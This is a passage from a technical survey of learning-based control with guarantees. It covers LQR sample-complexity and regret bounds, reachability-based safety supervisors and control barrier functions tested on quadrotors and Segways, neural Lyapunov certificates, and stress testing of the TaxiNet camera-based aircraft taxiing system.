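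$$\lVert \hat B - B\rVert \;\le\; \frac{16\,\sigma_w}{\sigma_u}\sqrt{\frac{(n+2p)\log(36/\delta)}{N}}$$

and a similar bound holds for Â. Both hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, if N is large enough. Halving the error bound takes four times as many trials.

The second half of the method designs a controller for every system within the error bounds ε_A and ε_B. Minimising the worst-case cost exactly is computationally intractable. Part of the trouble is that the effect of a disturbance k steps later depends on the power (A − BK)ᵏ, which is a complicated function of K. Dean and colleagues therefore used System Level Synthesis, a technique that searches directly over the responses of the closed loop. Let Φ_x(k) and Φ_u(k) describe how a disturbance affects the state and the input k steps later. They only have to satisfy the linear equations

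$$\Phi_x(k+1) = A\,\Phi_x(k) + B\,\Phi_u(k), \qquad \Phi_x(1) = I$$

and the controller follows from them.

The program solves these equations with the estimates Â and B̂ and treats the modelling error as an extra feedback loop around the estimated system. By the small-gain theorem, the real system is stable if the gain g of that extra loop is below one. Its cost is then limited as well:

$$J(A,B,K) \;\le\; \frac{J(\hat A,\hat B,K)}{1-g}$$

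The program minimises the right-hand side, with an upper bound in place of g. (J is the square root of the average cost in this formula, which changes only the constants in the results below.)

In the example with one state, g equals ε/(1 − |â − k|), where â is the midpoint of the interval and ε is half its width. For the interval from 0.9 to 1.3, g is below 1 exactly when the gain k is between 0.3 and 1.9. Every controller, including those with memory, has g of at least ε, so none passes the test for the wide interval, where ε is 1.2. A controller with memory would still work there, but the test also covers errors that change from step to step, which Dean and colleagues name as a source of conservatism. The engineer would need about 44% more trials to bring ε below 1 and obtain a guarantee.

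### The performance guarantee

Write J\* for the lowest cost that anyone could achieve with full knowledge of A and B, K\* for the gain that achieves it, and Ψ for the largest factor by which that ideal closed loop amplifies disturbances. Dean and colleagues proved that

$$\frac{J-J^*}{J^*} \;\le\; 5\,(\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B\lVert K^*\rVert)\,\Psi \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{(n+p)\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

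with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the middle expression is at most 1. The constant C depends on the system in two opposing ways. An unstable system amplifies the test inputs, so its response stands out from the noise and A is easy to estimate, but such a system is hard to control. A heavily damped system is easy to control and hard to estimate.

The guarantee covers a whole set of systems, but only linear ones whose state the controller can measure. It also does not account for limits on the state, such as a wall that a robot must not hit. Later methods address these limits with safety filters.

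The constants in the formula above are too large for practical use. Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system with three states and three inputs, with noise and test inputs of standard deviation 1. For 95% confidence, the formula would require about 1.5 million trials to bring the error bound on B̂ down to 0.1. They therefore estimated the errors with the bootstrap. They simulated new data from the fitted model 2,000 times, fitted a model to each simulated dataset and took the 95th percentile of the resulting errors. These estimates were about twice the true errors, but there is no proof in this setting that the bootstrap never underestimates them. For critical systems, they recommend the proven bounds, including a tighter version that uses the observed data.

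### What the experiment showed

The three states of the test system are slightly unstable and weakly connected, and the objective weights control effort 1,000 times as heavily as deviation from the target. Dean and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 100 times, with trials of six steps each. For comparison, they designed a nominal controller, which treats the estimates as exact.

After 60 trials, the nominal controller stabilised the real system in only about 80 of the 100 repetitions. In the rest, the designer would have had no warning, because the controller looks stable on the estimated model. When the robust method cannot find a controller that is safe for every candidate system, the program reports that the problem is infeasible, so the engineer knows to collect more data.

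When the nominal controller stabilised the system, it often had a lower cost than the robust ones. Dean and colleagues also tried a variant that keeps the stability condition but otherwise minimises the cost on the estimated model. This variant came much closer to the ideal cost than the full robust design, though they had no bound on its performance.

### Treating the estimate as exact

Certainty equivalence means designing the controller as if the estimated model were exact. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019), three of the same researchers, Mania, Tu and Recht, proved that if the estimates of both matrices are within ε of the truth, this controller's excess cost grows in proportion to ε² for small ε. The earlier guarantee for robust design grows in proportion to ε. Since the estimation error shrinks as 1/√N, the excess cost falls as 1/N instead of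 1/√N.

The reason is that the cost is flat around its minimum. For one state and one input, with noise variance σ², the excess cost of a gain k that stabilises the system is

$$J(k)-J(k^*) = \frac{\sigma^2\,(R+B^2P)\,(k-k^*)^2}{1-(A-Bk)^2}$$

A small error in the model causes a proportional error in k, which the formula squares. As A − Bk approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the cost grows without limit.

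Both effects appear in a one-state version of Dean and colleagues' test system, with B = 1 and the same cost weights. Suppose the estimate of a is 1.01 and the true value lies within 0.05 of it. Because the cost weights penalise effort so heavily, certainty equivalence gives a gain of only 0.042, just enough to stabilise the estimated system. The fixed gain with the smallest worst-case cost over the interval is 0.124. The table gives the average cost as a multiple of the noise variance.

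| True a | Lowest possible cost | Certainty equivalence | Worst-case design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.054 |
| 1.01 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.076 |
| 1.03 | 0.075 | 0.113 | 0.091 |
| 1.05 | 0.112 | unlimited | 0.115 |
| 1.06 | 0.132 | unlimited | 0.132 |

If the estimate is exactly right, worst-case design costs 73% more than necessary. If a is 1.05, certainty equivalence lets the state grow forever. For small errors, certainty equivalence is close to optimal. Its excess cost is 7.9% when a is 1.02, 1.7% when a is 1.015 and 0.4% when a is 1.0125.

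The two theorems also require very different levels of accuracy. For the system with a = 1.01, and with B estimated as well, the robust guarantee holds once the errors are below about 0.006. In Mania and colleagues' bound, the factor multiplying ε² is about 2 × 10¹², not counting a further unspecified constant, so the bound becomes useful only when the errors are around a millionth. It is evidently very loose, since certainty equivalence fails in the table only when the error exceeds 0.03. Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate.

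They also explain why the variant that only enforces stability did well. When the errors are small, the stability condition no longer restricts the choice of controller, so the program returns the certainty-equivalent one. An engineer can keep the condition as a safeguard and lose little once data are plentiful, which seems a better default than either pure approach.

The quadratic rate extends to LQG control, where the controller receives only noisy measurements. Doyle's counterexample shows that no single margin holds for all LQG controllers. The two results are compatible because the error that Mania and colleagues allow depends on the system.

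### Regret against adversarial disturbances

The analysis so far has considered the worst case over models and assumed that the noise is random. Disturbances such as a gust of wind or a passenger shifting in a seat may not follow a fixed distribution. H-infinity control guards against the worst possible sequence of disturbances, but this protection reduces performance when the actual disturbances are mild.

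Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues (2019), in *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*, call this approach "overly pessimistic" and measure performance by regret instead. An adversary picks any disturbances up to a fixed size W, and may also change the cost function at every step, as long as it stays convex. After T steps, one adds up the controller's costs and subtracts the total that the best fixed gain would have incurred on the same disturbances:

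$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t(x_t,u_t) \;-\; \min_{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t(x_t^K,u_t^K)$$

The minimum is over gains K that stabilise the system by a set margin, and x^K and u^K are the states and inputs that K would have produced. Nobody could have picked the best gain in advance, because that requires knowing all the disturbances.

Agarwal and colleagues assume that the program knows A and B. After each step it can then work out the disturbance that has just occurred, as w_t = x_{t+1} − Ax_t − Bu_t. It chooses its next input from the state and the last H disturbances:

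$$u_t = -Kx_t+\sum_{i=1}^{H}M_i\,w_{t-i}$$

The engineer supplies a fixed stabilising gain K, and the program learns the matrices M_i. The states and inputs are linear in these matrices, so the cost is convex in them and gradient descent works. The effects of past choices persist in the state, but they fade quickly under a stabilising gain, so a memory H that grows with log T is enough.

For every permitted sequence of disturbances, the regret is at most a constant times W²√T log T, so the average regret per step tends to zero as T grows. This limits how far the program's cost can exceed the benchmark's, but it doesn't limit the cost itself. If the disturbances are so large that every fixed gain performs badly, the program may perform just as badly and still have low regret. Keeping an aircraft within structural limits therefore requires a bound on the state. Regret is a suitable measure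 for a system that runs for a long time and can tolerate some poor steps early on.

*Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) later achieved regret that grows only logarithmically with T. It left open whether √T regret is possible when the disturbances are adversarial and the system is unknown. For random noise, Mania and colleagues had shown that certainty equivalence achieves about √T regret in an unknown system if the program keeps adding small random inputs to learn the dynamics. Regret there is the excess over the ideal average cost. An earlier method based on robust design had achieved T^(2/3). Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

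### Disturbances from a shifted distribution

Recent work has looked for guarantees between the average and the strict worst case. *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control* (2026) presents PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") as a source of such guarantees. The theory bounds the expected cost of a controller drawn at random from a learned distribution π, and the bound gets looser as π moves away from a distribution π₀ fixed before the data arrived.

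The usual form assumes that the disturbances in use follow the same distribution as those in training. Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, dropped that assumption by adding the Wasserstein set from the section on Waterbirds. Let R_ρ(K) be the worst expected cost of controller K over all disturbance distributions within distance ρ of the training distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ over n training trajectories,

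$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_\rho(K)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat R(K)+\rho L(K)\big]+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\sigma(K)^2]\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)+\log(n/\delta)\big)}{n-1}}$$

where R̂ is the average training cost, σ(K) limits how much the cost varies between trajectories, and KL measures how far π has moved from π₀. L(K) is the largest factor by which the closed loop turns a change in the disturbances into a change in cost. Herceg and Antunes compute it from the same response matrices that Dean and colleagues used. Earlier PAC-Bayes work on control had added a fixed penalty for distribution shift, which gave the optimiser no reason to prefer less sensitive controllers. Here the penalty is ρL(K), so minimising the bound favours controllers that amplify disturbances less.

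They tested the method in simulation on a double integrator, a simple model of an object's position and velocity, over ten steps. They trained on random disturbances and then shifted the mean of those disturbances within a radius of ρ = 0.08, a large shift given that a typical training disturbance trajectory had a length of about 0.09. The ordinary PAC-Bayes bound was below the actual test cost for every size of training set, so it was not a valid guarantee. The robust bound remained valid, and the robust controllers also had a lower test cost.

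The test is small, and the shift was chosen to lie inside the certified set, so the theory predicted that the robust bound would hold. The bound also applies to an average over random controllers, so a single controller drawn at random may exceed it. Most importantly, Herceg and Antunes assume that A and B are known exactly and leave model uncertainty to future work. Their guarantee covers a change in the disturbances and that of Dean and colleagues covers an error in the dynamics, but a machine outside the laboratory may well face both.

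## A quadrotor: keeping a learning controller inside a safe set

The LQR guarantees limit an average cost or keep the state bounded, but they don't rule out collisions. A small helicopter learning to fly near the ground must avoid hitting it on every attempt, including the first ones, when its controller is still bad. Earlier demonstrations had relied on an empty test track, a safety net or a human pilot who could take over. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) proposed a supervisor program that works with any learning algorithm and overrides it only when safety requires.

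The supervisor relies on a safe set, a set of states from which some controller can keep the system away from failure indefinitely. A quadrotor (a helicopter with four rotors) can be outside this set while still above the ground. If it is half a metre up and falling fast, it may be unable to stop in time, even at full thrust.

### The disturbance as an opponent

Fisac and colleagues modelled only the vertical motion, with altitude x₁ and vertical velocity x₂:

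$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = k_T u + k_0 + g + d(x)$$

The thrust command u lies between 0 and 1, g is gravity (−9.8 m/s²), and the researchers measured the constants k_T and k₀ with the vehicle on a scale. The disturbance d(x) is all the acceleration that the model leaves out, and it may vary with the state. Because d is unknown, the engineer supplies a range for it, initially ±1.5 m/s² in every state.

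To find the safe set, they treated the flight as a game. Let l(x) be the vehicle's distance from the nearer of two limits, the floor at 0 metres and the ceiling at 2.8 metres. The controller picks the thrust that keeps the smallest future value of l as large as possible, and an opponent picks disturbances within the range to make it as small as possible. If both play optimally, the result is the safety function

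$$V(x) = \inf_{\beta}\,\sup_{u}\,\inf_{t\ge 0}\; l(\xi(t))$$

where ξ is the path that starts at x and β is the opponent's strategy, which may react to the controller's actions but not foresee them. The safe set contains every state with V(x) ≥ 0.

Suppose full thrust in the model accelerates the vehicle upwards at 5 m/s², and the worst disturbance reduces this to 3.5 m/s². A vehicle falling at speed v then needs v²/7 metres to stop, so near the floor V is x₁ − v²/7. At 2 m/s the vehicle is safe only above 0.57 metres, compared with 0.4 metres without a disturbance.

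Most systems have no such formula. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes V numerically on a grid of states. The program starts with V = l and works backwards in time by solving

$$\min\Big\{\,l(x)-V,\;\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_{u}\min_{d}\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}f(x,u,d)\Big\}=0$$

where f is the model's rate of change of the state. The program lowers V at a state if the opponent can force the system towards lower values whatever the controller does, and it stops when V no longer changes. The same calculation gives a safe action κ\*(x), the thrust that raises V fastest against the worst disturbance. The supervisor lets the learning controller choose the thrust as long as V(x) is positive, and applies κ\*(x) as soon as it is not. If the range really contains the disturbance, the vehicle never leaves the safe set, however badly the learning controller behaves inside it.

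### Estimating the disturbance from flight data

A wide range leads to a small safe set, or even an empty one, and leaves the learning controller little room. A range that is too narrow makes the guarantee void. Fisac and colleagues therefore estimated the range in flight. Subtracting the acceleration that the model predicts from the measured one gives a sample of d at the current state. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby states have similar disturbances, turns these samples into a mean d̄(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every state. The new range is the central 95% interval:

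$$\hat{\mathcal D}(x) = \big[\,\bar d(x)-1.96\,\sigma(x),\;\; \bar d(x)+1.96\,\sigma(x)\,\big]$$

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the method, describes the resulting guarantee as combining probabilistic and worst-case analysis. The safety function covers every disturbance in the range. But even if the statistical model is right, the range has a 5% chance of missing the true disturbance at any given state, and a higher chance of missing it in at least one state.

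The range doesn't have to be right everywhere. Fisac and colleagues proved that if it is right at every state on a contour V = α, for some α ≥ 0, the safe action can keep the system from crossing that contour. One reliable contour between the vehicle and the boundary is therefore enough. Ideally, the supervisor would step in when the probability that such a contour exists falls too low. But that is a joint probability over many states, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 states at a time.

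On the quadrotor, Fisac and colleagues used a simpler check, in which the supervisor also takes over when new measurements make it too unlikely that the range is right at the current state. This check guarantees only that V will probably not fall in the next moment. They call it a "useful heuristic effort" where the stronger result does not apply.

### Three flights

In the first flight, the learning controller started in mid-air with all its weights at zero, so the quadrotor fell. Near the floor the supervisor applied full thrust, and the quadrotor hovered just above the ground. Control then switched rapidly between the two programs at the boundary of the safe set. This slowed the learning, because the algorithm learns from the results of its own commands, which the supervisor kept replacing. After about 40 seconds the learning controller got the quadrotor to climb. After 60 seconds the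 quadrotor roughly followed its target path, which alternated between heights of 1.5 and 0.1 metres, and it had not crashed.

In the second flight, the supervisor updated the disturbance range. The first update used only 10 seconds of data and made the range too narrow, which made the safe set too large. The measured disturbances soon came close to the edge of the range, and the check triggered several overrides that kept the vehicle away from the ground. An update based on 20 seconds of data gave a safe set between the first two in size, and these overrides stopped.

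For the third flight, Fisac and colleagues deliberately made the model wrong. They flew a lighter quadrotor with a fixed range of ±2 m/s², and after about 45 seconds they turned on a floor fan pointed slightly upwards. With the check off, the quadrotor repeatedly hit the ground, even though the supervisor was still applying its safe action. With the check on, the supervisor detected the mismatch and kept the quadrotor out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

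In the earlier example, such a crash happens if the real disturbance is −3 m/s² instead of −1.5. Full thrust then slows the fall at only 2 m/s², so a vehicle that starts braking at 0.57 metres, as the safety function allows, hits the floor at 1.3 m/s. The check helped in the experiment because the airflow grew stronger towards the floor, so the vehicle could measure the mismatch while it still had room to climb, which it could not do if a sudden gust hit it at the boundary.

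### Control barrier functions

A supervisor that acts only at the boundary tends to switch back and forth, as it did in the first flight. Control barrier functions restrict the controller earlier and more gradually. Let h(x) be a function that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, for a system of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. It is a barrier function if at every safe state some action u satisfies

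$$\dot h(x,u) = \frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \;\ge\; -\gamma\,h(x)$$

where γ is a positive rate constant. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of h on the right.) Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, but on the boundary it may not fall at all.

A safety filter takes the action u₀ that some other controller proposes and finds the closest one that meets this condition:

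$$u^* = \arg\min_{u}\;\lVert u-u_0\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\gamma\,h(x)$$

If u₀ already meets the condition, the filter doesn't change it. The condition is linear in u, so the filter solves a quadratic program, which a computer can do fast enough on a moving robot.

A simple example is the system ẋ = u with the safe region x ≤ 1, h = 1 − x and γ = 2. Here ḣ = −u, so the condition becomes u ≤ 2(1 − x). At x = 0.8, the filter cuts a proposed action of 1 to 0.4. If the controller keeps proposing 1 from there, the distance to the limit shrinks as 0.2e^(−2t) and never reaches zero.

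Now suppose that an unknown disturbance d of up to 0.1 in either direction also pushes on the system, so that ẋ = u + d. The filter has to assume the worst, d = 0.1, and the condition becomes

$$u \;\le\; 2(1-x)-0.1$$

which cuts the proposed action to 0.3. The table shows where x settles if the controller keeps pushing towards the limit and the real disturbance is constant.

| Real disturbance | Final x |
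|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.05 |

When the disturbance is milder than the filter assumes, the system gives up part of the safe region for nothing. When it is twice as strong, the system ends up outside and stays there. (Some later filters take the worst case over a DRO set of disturbance distributions instead of an interval.)

### Learning the error that affects safety

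Robust filters like this one can restrict a system too much, which led Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, to learn the model's error instead of covering all of it. They did not try to learn the full dynamics. A filter uses the model only to predict how fast h changes, so they wrote the real rate as the model's prediction plus two unknown terms:

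$$\dot h(x,u) = \dot h_{\text{model}}(x,u) + b(x) + a(x)^{\top}u$$

and trained neural networks to estimate a and b. The training is episodic. After each run, the program adds the new data to all the earlier data, fits the networks again and puts the corrected rate into the filter. A new filter takes the system to states that the old data don't cover, so the program blends it with the original filter and increases its share from run to run.

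The test machine was a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance, with a barrier function that limits how far and how fast it tips. In simulation, its mass and electrical properties differed by up to 15% from those in the filter's original model. With that model, the Segway broke the limit twice. After ten learning episodes, it stayed within the limit. On a real Segway, with a limit on the tipping speed alone, data from three runs was enough to remove a violation that the original filter had allowed.

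Neither the method nor its two test results guarantee safety. Taylor and colleagues fit their networks by ERM, which keeps the average error low but doesn't bound it at any particular state, and they note that safety degrades as the remaining error grows. They also assume that a barrier function valid for the model is valid for the real machine. The method is only suitable where some failures are acceptable, because the system can break the safety limits under the original filter during the runs that supply the data. Such failures are acceptable for a Segway in a laboratory, but Fisac and colleagues set out to avoid them.

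### When a camera supplies the state

So far every controller has known its state. Fisac and colleagues had a motion-capture system in the room, but most robots have to work out where they are from cameras and other sensors, often with a learned model. Sarah Dean, who had led the LQR study, also worked on this problem. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, assume that the estimate x̂ is at most ε away from the true state and tighten the condition to

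$$\dot h(\hat x,u)-\varepsilon\,\big(c_1+c_2\lVert u\rVert\big)\;\ge\;-\gamma\,h(\hat x)$$

The constants c₁ and c₂ limit how fast the terms of the original condition can change with the state. In the one-dimensional example, c₁ is 2 and c₂ is 0. If the camera reports x = 0.8 with an error of up to 0.05, the filter allows an action of at most 0.3, the same limit the plain filter would set at 0.85, the worst true position. In systems where the effect of an action depends on the state, c₂ is positive and strong actions carry an extra penalty.

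The same inequality also works in the other direction, as a specification for the perception system. Given a barrier function, it shows how large an error the filter can tolerate at each state. Dean and colleagues combine this with an error model in which accuracy depends on the amount of training data near the state x:

$$\lVert \hat x-x\rVert \;\le\; L r+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n_r(x)}}$$

Here n_r(x) is the number of training examples within distance r of x, and L and σ are constants. An engineer should therefore collect the most images where the tolerable error is smallest. Bounds that hold at every state are rare in machine learning, where most analyses bound the average error. Dean and colleagues had to rely on a simplified model to get theirs.

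The simulated Segway estimated its position and tilt from camera images, using a model trained on 800 labelled examples. It left the safe set with the ordinary filter but stayed inside with the robust filter, which was set for errors of up to 0.2. It stayed inside even though the largest error in that run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed limit. The theorem is sound, but its conditions were not proved for this Segway, because the constants c₁ and c₂ were estimated from slopes between neighbouring grid points, which can miss a steeper slope in between.

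### Trained certificates and verified ones

The Segway's designers wrote its barrier function by hand. For more complicated machines, researchers began to train neural networks as certificates, but a trained function may not have the properties that the theorem requires.

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, studied this for stability. A Lyapunov function W works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves:

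$$W(0)=0,\qquad W(x)>0 \;\text{ and }\; \dot W(x)<0 \;\text{ for } x\ne 0$$

If these conditions hold throughout a region, any set {W ≤ β} inside that region is a region of attraction. A system that starts in the set stays there and moves towards the target, so the set is also a safe set if it contains no failure states.

Their program trains the controller and a network for W together, starting from the LQR controller, on the loss

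$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\max(0,-W(x_i))+\max(0,\dot W(x_i))\Big)+W(0)^2$$

which is zero if no sampled state violates the conditions. A loss of zero makes W a *trained* certificate. It proves nothing about the states in between. If a violation covers 0.1% of the region, 500 random samples miss it about 61% of the time.

To obtain a *verified* certificate, Chang and colleagues pass the trained functions to dReal, a solver for nonlinear constraints, which searches the whole region for a state where W ≤ 0 or Ẇ ≥ 0. If it finds one, the program adds that state to the training data and trains again. If the solver reports that no such state exists, the answer is reliable. It can err only by returning a state that does not quite satisfy either inequality, which leads only to extra training. Attack and proof have the same separate roles here as in the first section, and training can stop only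 when the proof succeeds.

The method worked on four systems with two to six state variables, and its regions of attraction were several times larger than those of LQR. Verification took at most 8% of the training time, but verifying a two-link balancing robot with four state variables took about 760 times as long as verifying a pendulum with two.

The proofs have gaps. The solver skips a small ball around the target, where numerical errors would cause trouble. The published formula gives this ball a radius of 0.1 for the two-link robot, whose verified region has a radius of only 0.5. For that robot and for a hovering fan, Chang and colleagues also relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems, so the solver proved a little less than the theorem requires. All four proofs also assume that the equations of motion are exact.

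Later work made such checks faster and more exact and improved how controllers are obtained, but the verified systems hardly grew in number of state variables. dReal needed smooth networks, but *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (2024) uses ReLU networks and the mixed-integer programming described for ACAS Xu, on systems with two to four state variables. In 2025 the developers of alpha-beta-CROWN told Kaulen and colleagues that a new technique could cut the size and running time of neural Lyapunov problems by more than half. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used dReal again to certify a neural controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. Numerical calculations suggested that this controller works from a wider range of starting states than the proof covers. The ball has three state variables, compared with Chang and colleagues'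 six.

### When the filter has no answer

A filter is useless at a state where no action meets its condition, and a plausible barrier function can easily lead to such a state. Suppose h is the quadrotor's height and γ = 2. At 0.5 metres, the condition allows h to fall at 1 m/s at most. If the vehicle is already falling at 2 m/s, no thrust can meet the condition, because thrust takes time to change the velocity. The safety function x₁ − v²/7 avoids this problem by accounting for speed.

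Engineers often add a slack variable, which permits violations of the condition but penalizes them heavily. Dean and colleagues describe this for their own filter. The program then always returns an action, but it no longer guarantees safety. When the slack is large, the robot is in most danger and the theorem no longer applies.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can compute a valid function, but its grid becomes too large as state variables are added. With 100 points per variable, the quadrotor's two variables need 10,000 points, and six need a trillion. Tonkens and Herbert (2022), in *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, give six variables as the usual practical limit, and a quadrotor's full motion takes twelve to describe. Fisac and colleagues could use two because an on-board controller kept the vehicle level and handled its sideways motion separately.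 They point to methods that split a large system into loosely connected parts, which help only when the system has such parts.

### Repairing a barrier function

Tonkens and Herbert combined the two approaches. An expert or a learning algorithm supplies a candidate barrier function that may be too cautious or wrong, and a reachability program starts from it instead of from scratch. One form of the update is

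$$h_{k+1}(x)=h_k(x)+\Delta\,\min\Big\{0,\;\max_{u}\min_{d}\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x}f(x,u,d)\Big\}$$

where Δ is a small time step. If some action can stop h from falling at a state, even against the worst disturbance, the value there stays the same. Otherwise the program lowers it. Starting from height alone, the update would lower h for a falling quadrotor until it reached the safety function. This form can only shrink the safe set. A variant that also uses the distance to the failure states can enlarge a set that was too cautious.

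Tonkens and Herbert proved that each step leaves the function at least as safe as the one before, so a robot can use the intermediate results while the program runs. Those results may still be unsafe, because the function is guaranteed to be valid only once the calculation has converged.

The 2022 version ran in simulation, for a fixed environment. In *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026) extended the guarantee to bounded disturbances and ran the repair on ground vehicles and quadcopters while they were operating. The repair adapted to new obstacles and to wind missing from the original model. A faster version recomputes the function only where it needs changing. This brings the method close to what Fisac and colleagues wanted, a safe set that changes as the machine learns about its surroundings. A good starting point also saves computing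 time, but the program still needs a grid, and someone still has to specify the maximum wind strength.

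## TaxiNet: one aircraft system studied by several methods

The camera-based safety filter in the previous section needed a limit on the error in its position estimate. This limit is hard to establish for a real camera, because no formula gives every image the camera might capture from a given position. Several research groups have worked on this problem with TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. Boeing developed TaxiNet for a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA.

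A camera on the right wing photographs the ground ahead. From each image a neural network estimates the cross-track error p, which is the distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error θ, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A simple controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Researchers at Stanford, who simulated a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second, used the rule

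$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta$$

with angles in degrees. If the aircraft is 5 metres to one side and pointing 10 degrees further away, the rule steers it back at 8.1 degrees.

### Why one image is not enough

The certificates for MNIST and ImageNet each concern a single image. A similar certificate for TaxiNet could prove that small changes to one image shift the steering angle by at most some amount, but the effect on the aircraft depends on how long the error lasts. The Stanford researchers modelled the motion as

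$$p \leftarrow p + v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t\,\tan\phi$$

where v is the speed and L, also 5, is the distance in metres between the front and back wheels. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline, the controller updates the steering once a second, and an error in the estimates adds 7.4 degrees to the steering angle. If the error lasts one second, the aircraft drifts about 1.1 metres and comes back. If it never goes away, the aircraft settles where 0.74p equals 7.4, which is 10 metres from the centreline and exactly at the edge of the runway.

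### Adaptive stress testing

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore looked for whole sequences of disturbances. They trained a network far smaller than Boeing's, with 32 ReLU units. To shrink its input, they cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converted the picture to greyscale and divided it into 128 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. They averaged the 16 brightest pixels in each square, which kept the painted lines visible, and shifted all the values so that their mean was 0.5. The network's input was the resulting image of 8 by 16 pixels.

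In 400 ordinary runs on the flight simulator X-Plane, the aircraft was never more than 1.02 metres from the centreline after 20 seconds. Adaptive stress testing then used reinforcement learning against the controller. Once a second, the learning program chooses a disturbance a to the image, and it looks for the most likely sequence that takes the aircraft more than 10 metres off the centreline:

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}}\;\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} p(a_i) \quad\text{subject to failure at step } t$$

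There are far too many ways to change 128 pixels for the program to choose among them, so it chooses only a size δ and a direction, left or right. Marabou, a successor to the Reluplex verifier, then finds the change of at most δ per pixel that moves the steering furthest in that direction. Julian and colleagues assumed that δ follows a normal distribution, which makes small disturbances more likely than large ones.

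The program found no failure when it could change brightness by at most 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a limit of 0.028, it took the aircraft off the runway in 26 steps. With a limit of 0.04, it could do so by always pushing the aircraft left. At 0.035 a constant push was too weak, and the program learned to turn the aircraft right and then sharply left. This worked only when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes, where the network was easier to fool.

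The attack caused no failures at 0.027, but this does not prove that the system is safe at that level. The word "likely" can also mislead, because the assumed probability depends only on the size of a disturbance, not on how unlikely dirt or glare is to form the worst possible pattern every second. When the researchers replaced Marabou's patterns with the most harmful of 5,000 random ones at each step, changes of 0.035 never took the aircraft more than 5 metres off the centreline.

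### Weather, shadows and crossing runways

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, looked for failures that could happen in ordinary airport conditions. They described a range of situations in a programming language called Scenic, then used the VerifAI toolkit to search that range for cases where Boeing's own design violated a requirement.

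Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Many tests started up to 8 metres away, so the researchers gave the aircraft 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. They varied the starting position and heading, time of day, clouds and rain. In about 4,000 runs, the aircraft met this weaker requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time.

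VerifAI records the margin by which each run passes or fails, and plotting these margins against each condition revealed several causes of failure. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning. About 1,450 metres along the runway, where a crossing runway hides the markings, the aircraft veered off completely. The network also did badly on clear afternoons, when the runway was bright and easy to see. Fremont and colleagues suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon and is much fainter under cloud. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. They also repeated failed runs with the controller using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates, and all of these runs succeeded, which showed that the network was at fault.

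They then retrained it with the same number of images as before, drawn from the wider range of conditions:

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of all conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| More evenly spread sample | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

The last network did worse than the other two retrained ones on the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though they stress that TaxiNet is a prototype. The percentages do not predict failure rates at a real airport, because they depend on the chosen mix of conditions, which included starts at up to 30 degrees to the centreline. The causes of failure are more useful because engineers can act on them, but the method cannot rule out causes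 outside the simulated range.

### A probability of failure

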